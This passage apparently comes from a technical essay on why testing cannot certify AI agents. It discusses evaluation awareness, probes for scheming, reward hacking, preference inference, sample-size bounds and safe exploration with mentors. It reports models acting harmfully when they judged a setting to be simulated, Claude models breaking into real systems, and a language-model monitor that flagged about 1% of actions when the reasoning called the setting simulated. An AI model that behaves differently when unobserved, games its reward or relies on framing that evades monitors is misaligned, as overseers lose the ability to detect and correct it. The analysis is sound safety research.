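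The rates needn't be zero, though, because a model can be wrong about whether it is in a test or in real use. Suppose a coding agent mistakes one in 10,000 real tasks for a simulation and acts harmfully in 31% of those. At a million tasks a day, it would take 31 harmful actions daily without ever knowingly harming anyone. Anthropic points out that much of its models' training takes place in simulated environments, so the models may lean towards assuming they are in a simulation when they are unsure.

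### Making tests more realistic

If a model can't tell tests from real use, its behaviour can't depend on the difference. Santos-Grueiro gives a quantitative version of this. Suppose that a test and real use are equally likely beforehand, and that the model's observations carry I nats of information about which one it is in (0.69 nats would identify the setting with certainty). Then the total variation distance between the model's behaviour in the two settings is at most √(2I).

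This is reassuring only if I is very small. For the formula to guarantee a difference in behaviour below 0.1 percentage points, I must be at most half a millionth of a nat. Confirming that I is this small would be about as hard as measuring the total variation distance itself.

Replaying real conversations, as OpenAI did, removes many of the cues because people wrote the messages for their own purposes. Some cues remain because the earlier replies in each conversation come from an older model. Li and colleagues deleted up to nine messages from the end of real conversations and had another model rewrite them. The identity of the original model still explained between 8% and 11% of the variation in how test-like the conversations looked. Rewriting the end therefore leaves traces of the original, though this doesn't show that models recognize the replays. Anthropic's simulations have a similar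 problem because the simulated people's messages can read as if an AI wrote them.

Even if a model can't tell a realistic test from real use, it may still recognise some real use as real. *Deployment Awareness* argues that this ability matters more than the ability to recognise tests, because some real situations would be hard for any test to imitate. A limited release avoids that difficulty because its tasks are real.

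### Looking inside the model

Evidence from inside a network can help when its outputs can't. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 5% chance that a model is scheming, and a probe raises an alarm for 90% of schemers and 10% of honest models. If the probe raises no alarm, the probability of scheming falls to about 0.6%.

Those two percentages are hard to know. Researchers can measure them on models deliberately trained to misbehave, but they have to assume that a naturally arising schemer would look similar inside, which is induction from one set of models to another. Heidari and colleagues' results also show that a probe can pick up a real difference between tests and ordinary messages but barely predict what the model says about it. Anthropic used two methods to read its models' internal activity in the incidents, and describes the results as only weakly suggestive. One of the methods translates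 the activity into sentences, which are sometimes made up.

Srivastava derives the number of samples needed to estimate a failure rate with the help of a probe that detects triggers. The probe's quality, γ, is the share of triggers it flags, plus the share of other inputs it correctly leaves alone, minus 1. A useless probe scores 0 and a perfect one scores 1. To estimate the failure rate in use to within a margin r, with confidence 1 − δ, the theorem asks for

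18 × ln(12/δ) / (γ² × r²)

samples from tests and as many from real use. For a probe that is right 90% of the time on both kinds of input, a margin of one percentage point and 95% confidence, that is about 1.5 million of each.

Even this number is too optimistic, because the proof corrects for the probe's mistakes with a formula that is usually wrong. Suppose 10% of real tasks are triggers, and the agent fails on all of them and on nothing else. With the same probe and unlimited data from real use, the method would estimate the failure rate at 1.2%, when the true rate is 10%.

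A developer who has scored samples from real use doesn't need the probe for this purpose, because Hoeffding's inequality gives the same margin and confidence from about 18,400 such samples. Probes are more useful before release, when the developer has no samples from real use, but the theorem doesn't cover that case.

Reading a model's written reasoning is simpler than probing its internal activity, and Anthropic trusts it more, but it can also mislead. One of Anthropic's monitors, itself a language model, flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident because the reasoning described the setting as simulated. Without the reasoning, the monitor flagged about half of the actions.

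### Cars that recognised their tests

In September 2015, the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of selling diesel cars whose software switched on the full emission controls only when the steering, speed and other readings matched a laboratory test. On the road, the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. Srivastava's theorem applies to these cars as well as to a coding agent, with ordinary driving as the trigger, and more laboratory tests of the same kind would not have revealed the excess emissions.

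The limit also applies outside AI, although few other products can tell a test from real use so easily. A bridge carries a load the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, and a drug's chemistry doesn't depend on whether the patient is in a trial. Volkswagen's engineers had to write the test-detecting software on purpose, whereas language models have become able to recognise many tests without anyone setting out to teach them.

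The methods that exposed the diesel cars' excess emissions are harder to apply to AI models. Researchers at West Virginia University fitted measuring equipment to a few cars and drove them on ordinary roads, which worked because the excess appeared in normal driving and a sensor could measure it. If an AI agent deletes files on one real task in a million, watching a few users for a few weeks will probably reveal nothing, and a person may have to judge whether each deletion was wrong. Investigators could also examine the cars' software for the instructions that detected a test, because programmers had written them, but nobody can yet read a large network's weights in that way.

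## When the measured goal is not the intended one

Suppose the coding agent's developer has solved every problem described so far. The test tasks come from the same distribution as real ones, the agent can't tell the two apart, and it has passed millions of tests. The certificate still covers only the loss the testers measured, and an agent that never breaks an explicit prohibition may still delete files that users wanted to keep.

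Pursuing a measured goal that nearly matches the intended one may still make the outcome worse. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, describe a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. Its owner values the clean rooms at 1, 1.5 and 3, but the robot scores one point per room cleaned. If it switches from cleaning only the kitchen to cleaning the attic and the bedroom, its score rises from 1 to 2 while the value to the owner falls from 3 to 2.5. If the owner valued the rooms at 1, 1.5 and 2, no switch between sets of rooms could raise the score and lower the value.

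Skalse and colleagues call two rewards hackable if some change in behaviour raises one and lowers the other. They prove that if an agent may choose its actions with any probabilities, a measured reward and the true reward are hackable unless they rank all behaviours identically or one of them is the same for all behaviours. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each situation. If two such sums rank behaviours differently and neither is constant, some change in those frequencies raises one and lowers the other.

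This shows that a harmful change exists, but not that training will find it. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls the definition "particularly strict" and proves a guarantee for a much narrower comparison between a trusted reference policy and the best policy under a repaired reward.

### Inferring what someone wants from what they do

A developer who can't write down what users want could try to infer it from their behaviour. *Inverse reinforcement learning* does this by looking for a reward function (a score for each action in each situation) that explains what a person does.

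*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) gives the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. She has a full house, which loses only if Bob holds the two remaining tens. Bob has been playing very confidently, but Alice calls. Two opposite goals could explain her call. She may want to win money, and judge from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and take his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

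"Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents" (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2018) describes a person by a pair consisting of a reward function and a *planner*, the rule that turns the reward function into behaviour and reflects all the person's skills and biases. Any reward function is compatible with any behaviour, because one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour.

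Suppose a user has a folder of photographs and an old build folder, and either keeps or deletes each. That makes four possible behaviours and four possible sets of preferences. A planner assigns one behaviour to each set of preferences, so there are 4⁴ = 256 planners. If the user keeps both folders, then for each set of preferences, exactly 64 planners produce this behaviour. If all planners are equally likely, we therefore learn nothing from the user's behaviour about which folders they want to keep.

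An assumption about the planner restores an answer, but the answer depends on the assumption. The table starts from equal probabilities for the four sets of preferences:

| Assumption about the user | Wants to keep both | Wants to keep only one | Wants to delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (all 256 planners equally likely) | 25% | 50% | 25% |
| Always does what they prefer | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Errs 10% of the time, independently for each folder | 81% | 18% | 1% |
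| Always does the opposite of what they prefer | 0% | 0% | 100% |

Most methods use some version of the third assumption, that people are rational apart from random errors. It works badly if the errors are systematic. Suppose the user wants the build folder gone but has forgotten it exists. After they have left it in place ten times when they could have deleted it, the 10% error rate gives odds of about 3.5 billion to one that they want to keep it.

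Armstrong and Mindermann also consider an AI that must act for a person without knowing their reward function. Whatever the AI does, there is some reward function under which its shortfall is at least half the worst possible shortfall. This ambiguity about the reward function, unlike older ones in the field, may remain even after someone has observed the person in many different environments.

### Why simplicity does not settle the question

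For spam and airline delays, a preference for simple patterns was a good answer to the no-free-lunch theorems. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it doesn't help here. They measure simplicity by program length (Kolmogorov complexity) and point out that three absurd explanations of a person's behaviour are all very short:

- The person has no preferences and simply behaves this way.
- The person's only preference is to do whatever they in fact do.
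- The person wants to avoid doing whatever they in fact do, and always picks the option they want least.

Each of these explanations needs only a program for the behaviour plus a few more lines. No explanation can be much shorter than that, because running any correct explanation produces the behaviour.

Armstrong and Mindermann then argue that the explanation most people would accept is longer. It has to specify, for instance, how strongly irrelevant numbers affect what someone will pay, and why the effect is stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree about which choices are irrational, and one person's judgement can change with the order of the questions. They call this claim a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

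This part is weaker, because although a full account of someone's preferences and biases is long, so is any program that reproduces everything they do, and the full account might be the shortest such program. Similarly, few physicists worry that a bare list of events is simpler than laws with initial conditions.

This objection does not apply to another of their results. If we reverse all of a person's preferences and also assume that they pursue the opposite of what they prefer, the predicted behaviour stays the same. The reversed explanation is about as simple as the original, because it only adds two minus signs. Engineers often describe a choice as minimising a cost and economists as maximising a utility, and which description is shorter depends on the language used to write them. An AI that correctly inferred the cost and then tried to increase it would do the opposite of what the person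 wanted.

Assuming that people usually do better than chance at getting what they want rules out this reversal. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative* because observing behaviour cannot establish them. People evidently share many of them, as they often agree about what others want. *Learning human preferences* (Armstrong, 2020) leaves open how many an AI would need. If a few labelled examples of biases and preferences are enough, the AI could use them to interpret everything people have written about psychology, which would otherwise be just more behaviour to explain.

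In the pessimistic case, the brain uses much of the same machinery for preferences and biases. Moral ideas about purity, for example, draw on disgust. An AI might then sort the labelled examples correctly but make large errors on other cases. More intelligence wouldn't help, because the categories would be poorly separated.

### What ideal data could reveal

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) shows which reward functions can be distinguished from unlimited data when the planner is known.

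Some of the remaining ambiguity is harmless. If a reward function gives someone 5 points for entering a room and takes 5 away when they leave, they have no extra reason to visit. (With discounting, the two amounts must differ slightly to cancel out.) Observing behaviour can't distinguish between reward functions that differ only in this way, but the same behaviour is optimal under each, so it doesn't matter which one a developer uses.

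Other ambiguities do matter. Suppose a user always ranks a quick job above a slow one, and a slow one above losing files. Scores of 1, 0 and −1 fit this ranking, but so do 1, 0 and −1,000,000. A shortcut that finishes quickly but has a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing files is worth about 0.998 under the first set of scores and about −999 under the second. No number of error-free rankings of outcomes can reveal which set is right, but asking the user to compare gambles can.

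A person's errors can also reveal how much more they value one option than another, if the errors follow a known formula. In one common formula, people pick the worse option more often when the two are closer in value. Under it, someone who picks the better option 73% of the time values it one unit more, and someone who picks it 88% of the time values it two units more. This inference requires the formula to be exactly right and the same comparison to come up many times.

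A reward learned in one environment may also fail in another. Suppose a clean-up command succeeds half the time in training. A reward of 1 for either result averages 1, and so does a reward of 11 for success and −9 for failure. Demonstrations depend only on the average, so they can't distinguish the two. If the command fails 90% of the time in use, the first reward still averages 1, but the second averages −7. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the environment changes in enough places, a reward that fits demonstrations from the old one could make essentially any behavior optimal in the new one. Comparisons of individual results, or demonstrations from several environments, would reduce the ambiguity.

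Economists who infer preferences from people's choices have the same problem, and *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains it by counting unknowns. With 10 situations and 4 actions, there are 40 rewards to find, but behaviour supplies only 30 independent numbers because the probabilities of the four actions in each situation add up to 1. Finding the rewards therefore requires ten more restrictions, and one way to supply them is to fix the reward of one "anchor" action in each situation. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), assuming instead that rewards depend only on the situation determines them up to a constant in some environments.

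Such restrictions produce a unique answer, but not necessarily the right one. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that if people don't choose as the model assumes, the model still implies a definite reward, which may differ from their real one. The models are certainly wrong in places. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) doubt that anyone could ever remove every error from a model of human behaviour. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) adds that even models of imperfect people usually assume that their behaviour stays fixed while they learn.

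A wrong model could still be good enough, though. Skalse and Abate cite an experimental study in which wrong models sometimes caused large errors in the inferred reward, but the errors shrank as the models became more accurate. In practice, how accurate a model needs to be matters more than whether it can be perfectly accurate.

### When nobody can supply the label

All the sampling bounds assume that someone can score each output. Anyone can score a weather forecast by checking the next day's weather, regardless of how the forecaster reached the prediction or whether anyone else could have made it.

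A proof checker provides an equally good test when the task is to prove a precisely stated theorem, because it can confirm even a proof that no person could have found. In most other work, a person has to judge the result and may make mistakes that nobody discovers. For example, people usually notice when an agent has deleted a folder, but they may never find a security hole in the agent's code.

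Suppose reviewers notice only one such hole in ten. If they review 3,000 tasks and find none, the 3/n rule limits the rate of holes they would have noticed to 0.1% of tasks, so the real rate could be as high as 1%. If the agent also makes a kind of mistake that reviewers never notice, no number of reviews can put a limit on how often it happens.

A developer could estimate how much reviewers miss by planting security holes in the code and counting how many the reviewers find. But people already know how to make the planted holes. Using the results to predict how well reviewers would spot a more skilful agent's mistakes is induction from easier cases to harder ones, and there are no labels for the harder cases to check the prediction against.

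People's judgements also depend on what they think the agent can do. A steep short cut is better than a long detour only if the robot won't fall. *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (2025) reports a human study in which changing people's beliefs about an agent's abilities changed which behaviour they preferred. The same rater could therefore label the same pair of outputs differently after reading an optimistic description of the model.

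### A distribution over requirements

If no single loss captures what users want, a developer can write many narrower ones. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds a theory called Aligned-PAC on this idea. It concerns generalization to new losses as well as new examples, whereas ordinary PAC bounds concern only new examples under one fixed loss.

A requirement in this theory has three parts: a loss, a distribution of situations, and a threshold for the average loss. For the coding agent, one requirement might be that it deletes files outside a folder on at most 1% of tasks where that folder contains links to other folders. The requirements are themselves drawn from a distribution, and the aim is to minimise the probability that the agent violates a randomly drawn one.

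Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua illustrate the advantage with self-driving cars. Suppose one model predicts human driving slightly better than another on wide, empty roads but handles rare hazards much worse. It may still have the lower average loss because hazards are rare. If hazards have their own requirement, measured on situations where they are common, good driving on empty roads can't make up for failing it. Once a model meets a requirement's threshold, further improvement on that requirement doesn't count.

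#### Estimating the gap

A model may meet the requirements it was trained on and fail others. To measure this, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua square the amount by which the model exceeds each requirement's threshold and average the squares, first over the training requirements and then over the whole distribution of requirements. The difference between the two averages is the *misalignment gap*. A small gap is reassuring only if the model also does well on the training requirements, since a model that fails everywhere can also have a small gap.

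Their first theorem covers the simplest way to estimate the gap, which is to test every sampled requirement on the same number of examples. For an estimate within 0.01 of the true gap with 95% confidence, its formula gives about 350,000 fresh requirements and 70 million examples. Their second theorem covers a method that needs fewer examples. It tests most requirements roughly and only a few thoroughly, then uses the thorough tests to correct the rough ones. With this method, halving the permitted error multiplies the number of examples by about four instead of eight.

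A third theorem shows that no method can do better by more than a constant factor in the worst case. Estimating the gap can be as hard as telling apart two coins whose chances of heads differ by about ε, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Many requirements are needed even if each is tested perfectly, because a small sample of them might be unrepresentative.

#### The margin certificate

It is much cheaper to certify that serious violations are uncommon. Let ε be the share of requirements that the model may seriously violate, γ the excess over a threshold that counts as serious, and δ the permitted chance of certifying a model that doesn't qualify. The tester draws

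n = 2 ln(1/δ) / ε requirements and k = ln 2 / (2γ²) examples for each,

rounding both up, and accepts the model only if its average loss is within the threshold on every one. For ε = 0.01, δ = 0.05 and γ = 0.1, that is 600 requirements with 35 examples each, or 21,000 examples.

The proof takes two steps:

1. By Hoeffding's inequality, if the model exceeds a threshold by more than 0.1, a test on 35 examples has at least a 50% chance of exposing it.
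2. If more than 1% of requirements have such violations, each requirement drawn has at least a 0.5% chance of exposing one. The chance that all 600 tests miss is then at most 0.995⁶⁰⁰, or about 4.9%.

This is the 3/n rule applied to requirements instead of tasks. The number doubles from 300 to 600 because each test may miss half of the serious violations.

A margin of γ = 0.1 is loose for rare failures. If a requirement allowed an agent to delete files outside the folder on 1% of tasks, the agent could do so on 11% without this counting as serious under the certificate. Reducing γ to 0.001 raises k to about 347,000 examples per requirement, or 208 million in all. For requirements that tolerate no failures, the exact formula behind the 3/n rule requires only about 693 examples each at the same γ, or 416,000 in all.

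The certificate also doesn't account for how important the violated requirements are. With 10,000 equally likely requirements, an agent could seriously violate 100 of them, including "never delete the backups", and still qualify.

#### What the theory leaves open

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua say that all their guarantees are relative to the chosen distribution of requirements. If nobody writes a requirement about Windows junctions, drawing more of the other requirements won't reveal the fault. Adding many near-duplicates of the same requirement doesn't help either. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua suggest that an AI could propose requirements and look for missing ones, but it might miss the same things as the model it was checking. Someone or something must also score the outputs against each requirement.

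The framework makes the normative assumptions visible. If a developer lists 10,000 requirements, other people can read and dispute each one as a claim about what users want. Inferring the unlisted requirements from the listed ones still takes induction, and the theory's basis for it is the assumption that both come from the same distribution, which is Hume's uniformity principle applied to goals.

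The other open question is how many requirements a model must train on before it satisfies new ones. The validation theorems don't answer this, because they apply to a model that is fixed before the fresh requirements are drawn. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua give a training method that satisfies all the training requirements. It repeatedly trains a model and gives more weight to the requirements that model violated most, then picks one of the trained models at random for each task.

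The method assumes that some model meets every requirement by some margin and that each round of training gets close to the best available result. Even then, the theorem needs about 30,000 rounds for 600 requirements, 95% confidence and an effective margin of 0.1. The guarantee covers the average over all the models from those rounds, so some of them may do badly, and it doesn't extend to requirements outside the training set.

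### Agreement among many people

The discussion so far has involved one user with one set of intentions, but a widely used agent has to satisfy many people who disagree. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2026) studies how much they would have to communicate to agree.

In his model, N participants, some human and some AI, start with different beliefs and private information. There are M objectives, each of which scores every possible state of the world from 0 to 1. The participants exchange messages until, for each objective, any two of them expect scores within ε of each other, with high probability. Nayebi proves that in some cases every possible method needs at least on the order of

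M × N² × log(1/ε)

bits of communication. Unlimited computing power doesn't reduce this number.

The bound is modest for small groups. With 100 objectives, 10 participants and ε = 0.01, it is about 66,000 bits, or roughly eight kilobytes, if we ignore the unknown constant factor. With 1,000 participants it is 10,000 times larger, about 83 megabytes. Communication becomes impossible in practice only if the number of objectives or participants is enormous, for example if every possible situation has its own objective. Nayebi therefore recommends agreeing on a small set of values instead of trying to encode all of them.

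He calls this a "No-Free-Lunch" principle, but it concerns the number of messages that participants must exchange, whereas Wolpert's theorems concern errors on unseen cases. It would hold even if no one had to predict anything about an untested model. It doesn't make agreement impossible, since he gives a procedure by which ideal reasoners always reach it. Agreement also doesn't imply that anyone is right, because participants who begin with the same mistaken belief agree without exchanging any messages.

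Another of Nayebi's results is closer to induction. If two participants' beliefs differ only about a very rare state, and they learn each other's beliefs by sampling, they may need a huge number of samples to detect the difference. From this and a related bound, Nayebi concludes that reward hacking is "globally inevitable" in large state spaces. That seems too strong, because the propositions construct bad cases for particular families of methods. His practical advice, to concentrate checks on the situations that matter most for safety, doesn't depend on that conclusion.

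### Medicine, schooling and advertising

The difference between measured and intended goals limits every field that works with measurements. Fields differ in whether the intended outcome eventually becomes visible and whether people recognise it when it does.

This problem is easier to handle in medicine. A trial may measure blood pressure when patients want to avoid strokes, and a drug could lower blood pressure without preventing strokes. But researchers can follow patients long enough to count strokes and deaths, and hardly anyone disputes that these are bad. This works less well for pain or quality of life, where researchers depend on what patients report.

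Schools find it harder to check exam results against the purpose of education, because the benefits may take decades to appear and people disagree about what they should be. Institutions also change their behavior to score better on the measure. Skalse, Howe and colleagues note that some universities rejected their best-qualified applicants to look more selective and improve their ratings.

Advertising is the example closest to alignment. Armstrong and Mindermann describe a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then concludes from their purchases that they really like the products. The purchases are consistent with the buyers' wishes having changed, so that they are now getting what they want, but also with their wishes having stayed the same and the advertisements having overridden them. Armstrong and Mindermann define overriding as putting people in situations where they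 act badly by their own reward function, so detecting it requires knowing that function, which behaviour can't reveal. Counting refunds and complaints helps only if we assume that people's later judgement is more reliable than their judgement when buying.

A coding agent has the same difficulty if its developer trains it on users' approval. It can earn approval by doing good work or by describing poor work persuasively. A user who could have done the work can usually tell the difference, but for jobs that only the agent can do, the user may have only the description to judge by.

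## Errors that cannot be undone

A user can have an agent's poor work redone, but if the agent posts the company's passwords on a public website, people who read the post will still know them after it is deleted. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts agents with chatbots, whose misstatements can be corrected in conversation. The same failure becomes a lasting change once the model can use tools, and an early irreversible step also limits which corrections are possible later.

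In sampling bounds, an irreversible failure counts the same as any other error, as it does in most of the theory of learning by trial and error. That theory's guarantee that mistakes will become rare is useful only if the learner survives the early ones.

### What regret allows

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards which actions work best. Theorists judge it by its *regret*, which is how much less reward it earned than the best policy in hindsight would have. A coding agent that has to find out which of two backup tools fails less often must try both, so it will sometimes use the worse one. Standard algorithms keep the regret after T tasks to roughly √T. If each mistake loses at most one unit of reward, that is about 1,000 units after a million tasks and 10,000 after a hundred million. The total keeps growing, but the average per task falls from 0.1% of a unit to 0.01%.

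Theorists call regret sublinear when it grows more slowly than the number of tasks, and they count a learner that achieves it as having learned its environment. This guarantee does not limit how early the mistakes come. It is useful as long as no single mistake does much more harm than the others.

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) gives an example with two possible worlds and two actions, in which one mistake ends all future reward. In the first world, action A always earns one unit of reward, and action B sends the learner to a state where it can never earn reward again. In the second world, the actions are swapped. The learner has no information about which world it is in.

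A learner that starts with A with probability p loses everything with probability 1 − p in the first world and p in the second. At least one of these probabilities is a half or more, so over a million steps every learner has an expected regret of about 500,000 or more in at least one of the two worlds. More data can't help, because the learner has none before the first step and, if it chooses wrongly, can no longer use what it learns.

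A prior would help. A learner that gives the first world a 99% probability will choose A, and if the prior is right, it will survive 99% of the time. But the learner must get that probability from something other than its own experience of the two actions.

### How learning theory usually avoids traps

Kosoy's *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023), a research programme for a mathematical theory of intelligent agents, calls a state like this a *trap* and lists traps among the main unsolved problems. If a learner has to allow for both worlds, no regret bound is possible. With a prior, computing the best action can still be intractable, even when there are only a few simple worlds. The agenda adds that traps are especially hard to avoid around other agents, because those agents have memories. The leaked passwords are an example.

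Most theorists exclude traps by assumption. Some assume the learner can always get back to where it was, and others assume the environment resets after each episode. A third approach judges the learner only from the position it has reached, so a learner that has fallen into a trap counts as doing perfectly well from then on. Kosoy points out that algorithms designed for standards like these eventually enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions at random.

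For a coding agent, a sandbox provides the resets. If the agent deletes everything in it, the developer can restore a copy. This works for any danger that the sandbox reproduces, but the sandbox may not reproduce Windows junctions.

### Agents that have to try everything

Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) showed in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* that a goal much weaker than low regret is still dangerous. An agent is *asymptotically optimal* if, in every environment that a computer program could simulate, it eventually acts as well as possible from wherever it has ended up. They proved that if the real environment offers no way to get near-maximal rewards forever, then with probability 1 every event either happens or becomes permanently out of such an agent's reach. One such event is the agent's own destruction, so the agent ends up either destroyed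 or so incapacitated that it can no longer destroy itself.

The proof has two steps:

1. The agent must keep trying everything. Suppose it tries some course of action ten times and then gives it up for good. There is a possible world, identical so far, in which the eleventh attempt brings maximal rewards forever, and in that world the agent would never become optimal.
2. If destruction stays within reach, some course of action has at least a fixed chance of causing it. With a 1% chance per attempt, the agent has a 0.7% chance of surviving 500 attempts, and the chance shrinks to zero as the attempts continue.

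The world in the first step is built like Goodman's grue, with a reward attached to the change. An agent could ignore such worlds if it gave them little weight, but an asymptotically optimal agent has to do well in all of them.

Cohen and colleagues conclude that safe exploration needs a different goal. One of them recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, but he never tried it and accepted that he might be missing out. A Bayesian agent can make the same choice. In one of the paper's examples, a familiar action always gives a reward of 0.5, while another gives nothing until some unknown date and 1 from then on. The agent starts with a 50% belief that the date never comes. Trying the second action once at the start is worthwhile because its expected value is 0.59, against 0.50 for the familiar action. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing,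 its belief that the date never comes rises to 99%, and trying again is no longer worthwhile. The agent will then miss the higher reward even if it becomes available at step 101.

The theorem doesn't cover a coding agent with fixed weights, since no one requires it to become optimal in every possible world. The theorem does give a reason to avoid a way of learning that developers could also adopt, by giving successive agents every kind of access to see which works best.

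### Learning from a mentor

A learner can get the missing information from someone who already has it. In Kosoy's version, the agent can hand any decision to an advisor who never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best action. The agent acts alone only when it is confident that its action is safe. Ignoring constants, over a planning horizon of a million steps the agent hands over about 32 decisions and loses about 3% of the achievable reward. Part of that loss comes from a remaining risk of disaster, because the algorithm discards possible worlds that have come to look improbable, and one of them may be the real one. The theorem also requires finite numbers of possible worlds, states and actions.

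*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) allows infinitely many situations. At each step the agent sees an input and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The payoff of an action is its probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step, and the agent's overall chance of survival is the product of these payoffs. If every step is 99.9999% safe, the chance of surviving a million steps is only about 37%.

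Regret here is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe minus the agent's. Sublinear regret would be too weak, so Plaut and colleagues require total regret to approach zero as the number of steps T grows. They also require the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero, since otherwise it could ask at every step. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in reality people see only whether a catastrophe happened, not how likely it was.

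The main assumption is *local generalization*. If the mentor showed the agent what to do in one situation, doing the same in a similar situation is almost as safe as doing what the mentor would do there. The extra risk is at most a constant L times the distance between the two situations.

#### When asking rarely is not enough

The paper shows that this assumption isn't sufficient. In the worst case, any agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps has regret approaching 1, which means it will almost certainly cause a catastrophe that the mentor would be certain to avoid.

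The proof divides the range of inputs into many small sections. In each one, one of two actions is perfectly safe and the other is slightly risky, and knowing the safe action in one section doesn't help predict the safe action in the next. Suppose there are a million steps, 10,000 sections and 1,000 questions, and L is 1. Even if the agent knows all the inputs in advance and asks each question in a different section, it has to guess in the other 9,000 and is wrong about half the time. It therefore takes about 450,000 wrong actions, each with an average risk of one in 40,000, which leaves it about a one in 77,000 chance of completing all the steps safely.

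#### When the mentor is predictable

The mentor in that proof follows a rule with thousands of unrelated exceptions. Plaut and colleagues' positive result covers mentors whose rule is easier to learn. The agent must know a class of policies that contains the mentor's. Either this class has a finite VC dimension and the inputs aren't too concentrated in a few places, or it has a finite *Littlestone dimension*, which is the number of mistakes an adversary choosing the inputs can force on the best possible learner. These are also standard conditions for learning when mistakes are harmless.

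One part of the algorithm keeps a weight for each candidate policy, lowers the weights of policies that the mentor's answers contradict, and proposes an action. The other part checks whether the mentor has recommended that action in a similar situation, and if not, the agent asks the mentor. The first part limits how many mistakes the agent makes, and the second limits how much harm each one does, because the agent makes mistakes only in situations similar to ones where the mentor chose the same action. Both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks then approach zero.

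They approach it slowly if situations differ in many ways. A second paper, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, needs fewer questions. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the two bounds allow the following shares of a million steps to be questions:

| Number of dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
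| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |
| 100 | 97% | 93% |

A description of somebody's computer has far more than 100 dimensions, so these theorems allow a coding agent to ask about nearly everything. Real situations may vary in fewer ways that matter, which would help, but someone would have to identify those ways.

### Later extensions

An agent that never does anything useful can easily avoid catastrophe. In their 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues therefore also prove a guarantee about reward, for environments with irreversible changes, infinitely many states and no resets. They compare the agent with a mentor who starts in the same place and follows their own path. An agent that falls into a trap on the first step is therefore penalized for missing the reward the mentor later collects, even if it does its best inside the trap. They say the algorithm is not ready for practical use.

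*Learning When Not to Learn* (Liaw and Plaut, 2025) removes the mentor and lets the agent decline to act for a reward of zero. The reward for acting is at most 1 but can be arbitrarily negative. The agent starts with a policy that works in familiar situations, and similar situations give similar rewards. If situations are drawn independently from one fixed distribution, the agent achieves sublinear regret by acting only when a situation is close enough to familiar ones. If every situation is far from the familiar ones, no algorithm can achieve this, because the agent learns nothing by declining and acting could be ruinous. The model also assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false if the agent stops halfway through moving a live database.

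*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) describes an agent that is wary of novelty. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent believes that a reward of −L is also possible. If L is 1,000, the agent avoids any new scheme that it thinks has more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of leading to −1,000 forever, since no scheme can gain it more than 1. When the agent's forecast of its reward falls below a threshold, a mentor takes over.

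The agent provably will not be the first to cause any event with a sufficiently simple description; a mentor must have caused it before. "A file outside the project folder has disappeared" might be such an event. Once a mentor has deleted one file there for a good reason, this protection no longer covers the next deletion. The agent is also an idealised one that no computer could run exactly, and its caution weakens the guarantee on its performance. With L at 1,000, the formula comparing its performance with its mentors' gives no useful information about the first 10²⁰ steps.

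### What the mentor and the learner have to know

All the versions with a mentor rely on someone who knows a safe action, but that person need not be able to recognise every unsafe plan. Cohen and colleagues note that a mentor may never take certain dangerous courses of action, because they are complicated and unfamiliar, and yet fail to recognise them as dangerous. Ebtekar and Cohen likewise require only that the mentor can act safely. Coding agents, however, usually propose a command for a person to approve. Safety then depends on the person recognising the danger, and these theorems offer no guarantee for that case.

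Taking over from the AI can also be difficult. A person who would never have started a complicated database migration may not know how to stop one safely. For work that only the AI can do, there may be no suitable mentor. Plaut, Zhu and Russell suggest that if nobody can provide a mentor who is almost always safe, it may be better to avoid the application.

The learner has to recognise unfamiliar situations. The algorithms of Plaut and colleagues need an exact measure of distance between situations, and the 2025 paper compares this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has. Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution* says that researchers have studied such detection widely for image classification but less for agents.

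The junction failure shows why this is hard, because a folder containing a junction looks almost exactly like an ordinary folder but the safe action is different. Local generalization fails if distance is measured by appearance, and holds only if the measure already gives weight to junctions. An agent that mistakes a junction for an ordinary folder has no reason to ask.

Developers can also put the rule in words. In the model specification included in *SIGMA* (2026), a model should check in when it is uncertain about what the people in charge want, and should accept a worse expected outcome in exchange for less variance when an action may be irreversible. This is the same idea as the pessimistic algorithms, but without their proofs. It depends on the model noticing that an action is irreversible, which the Claude models that broke into real systems while treating them as simulated failed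 to do.

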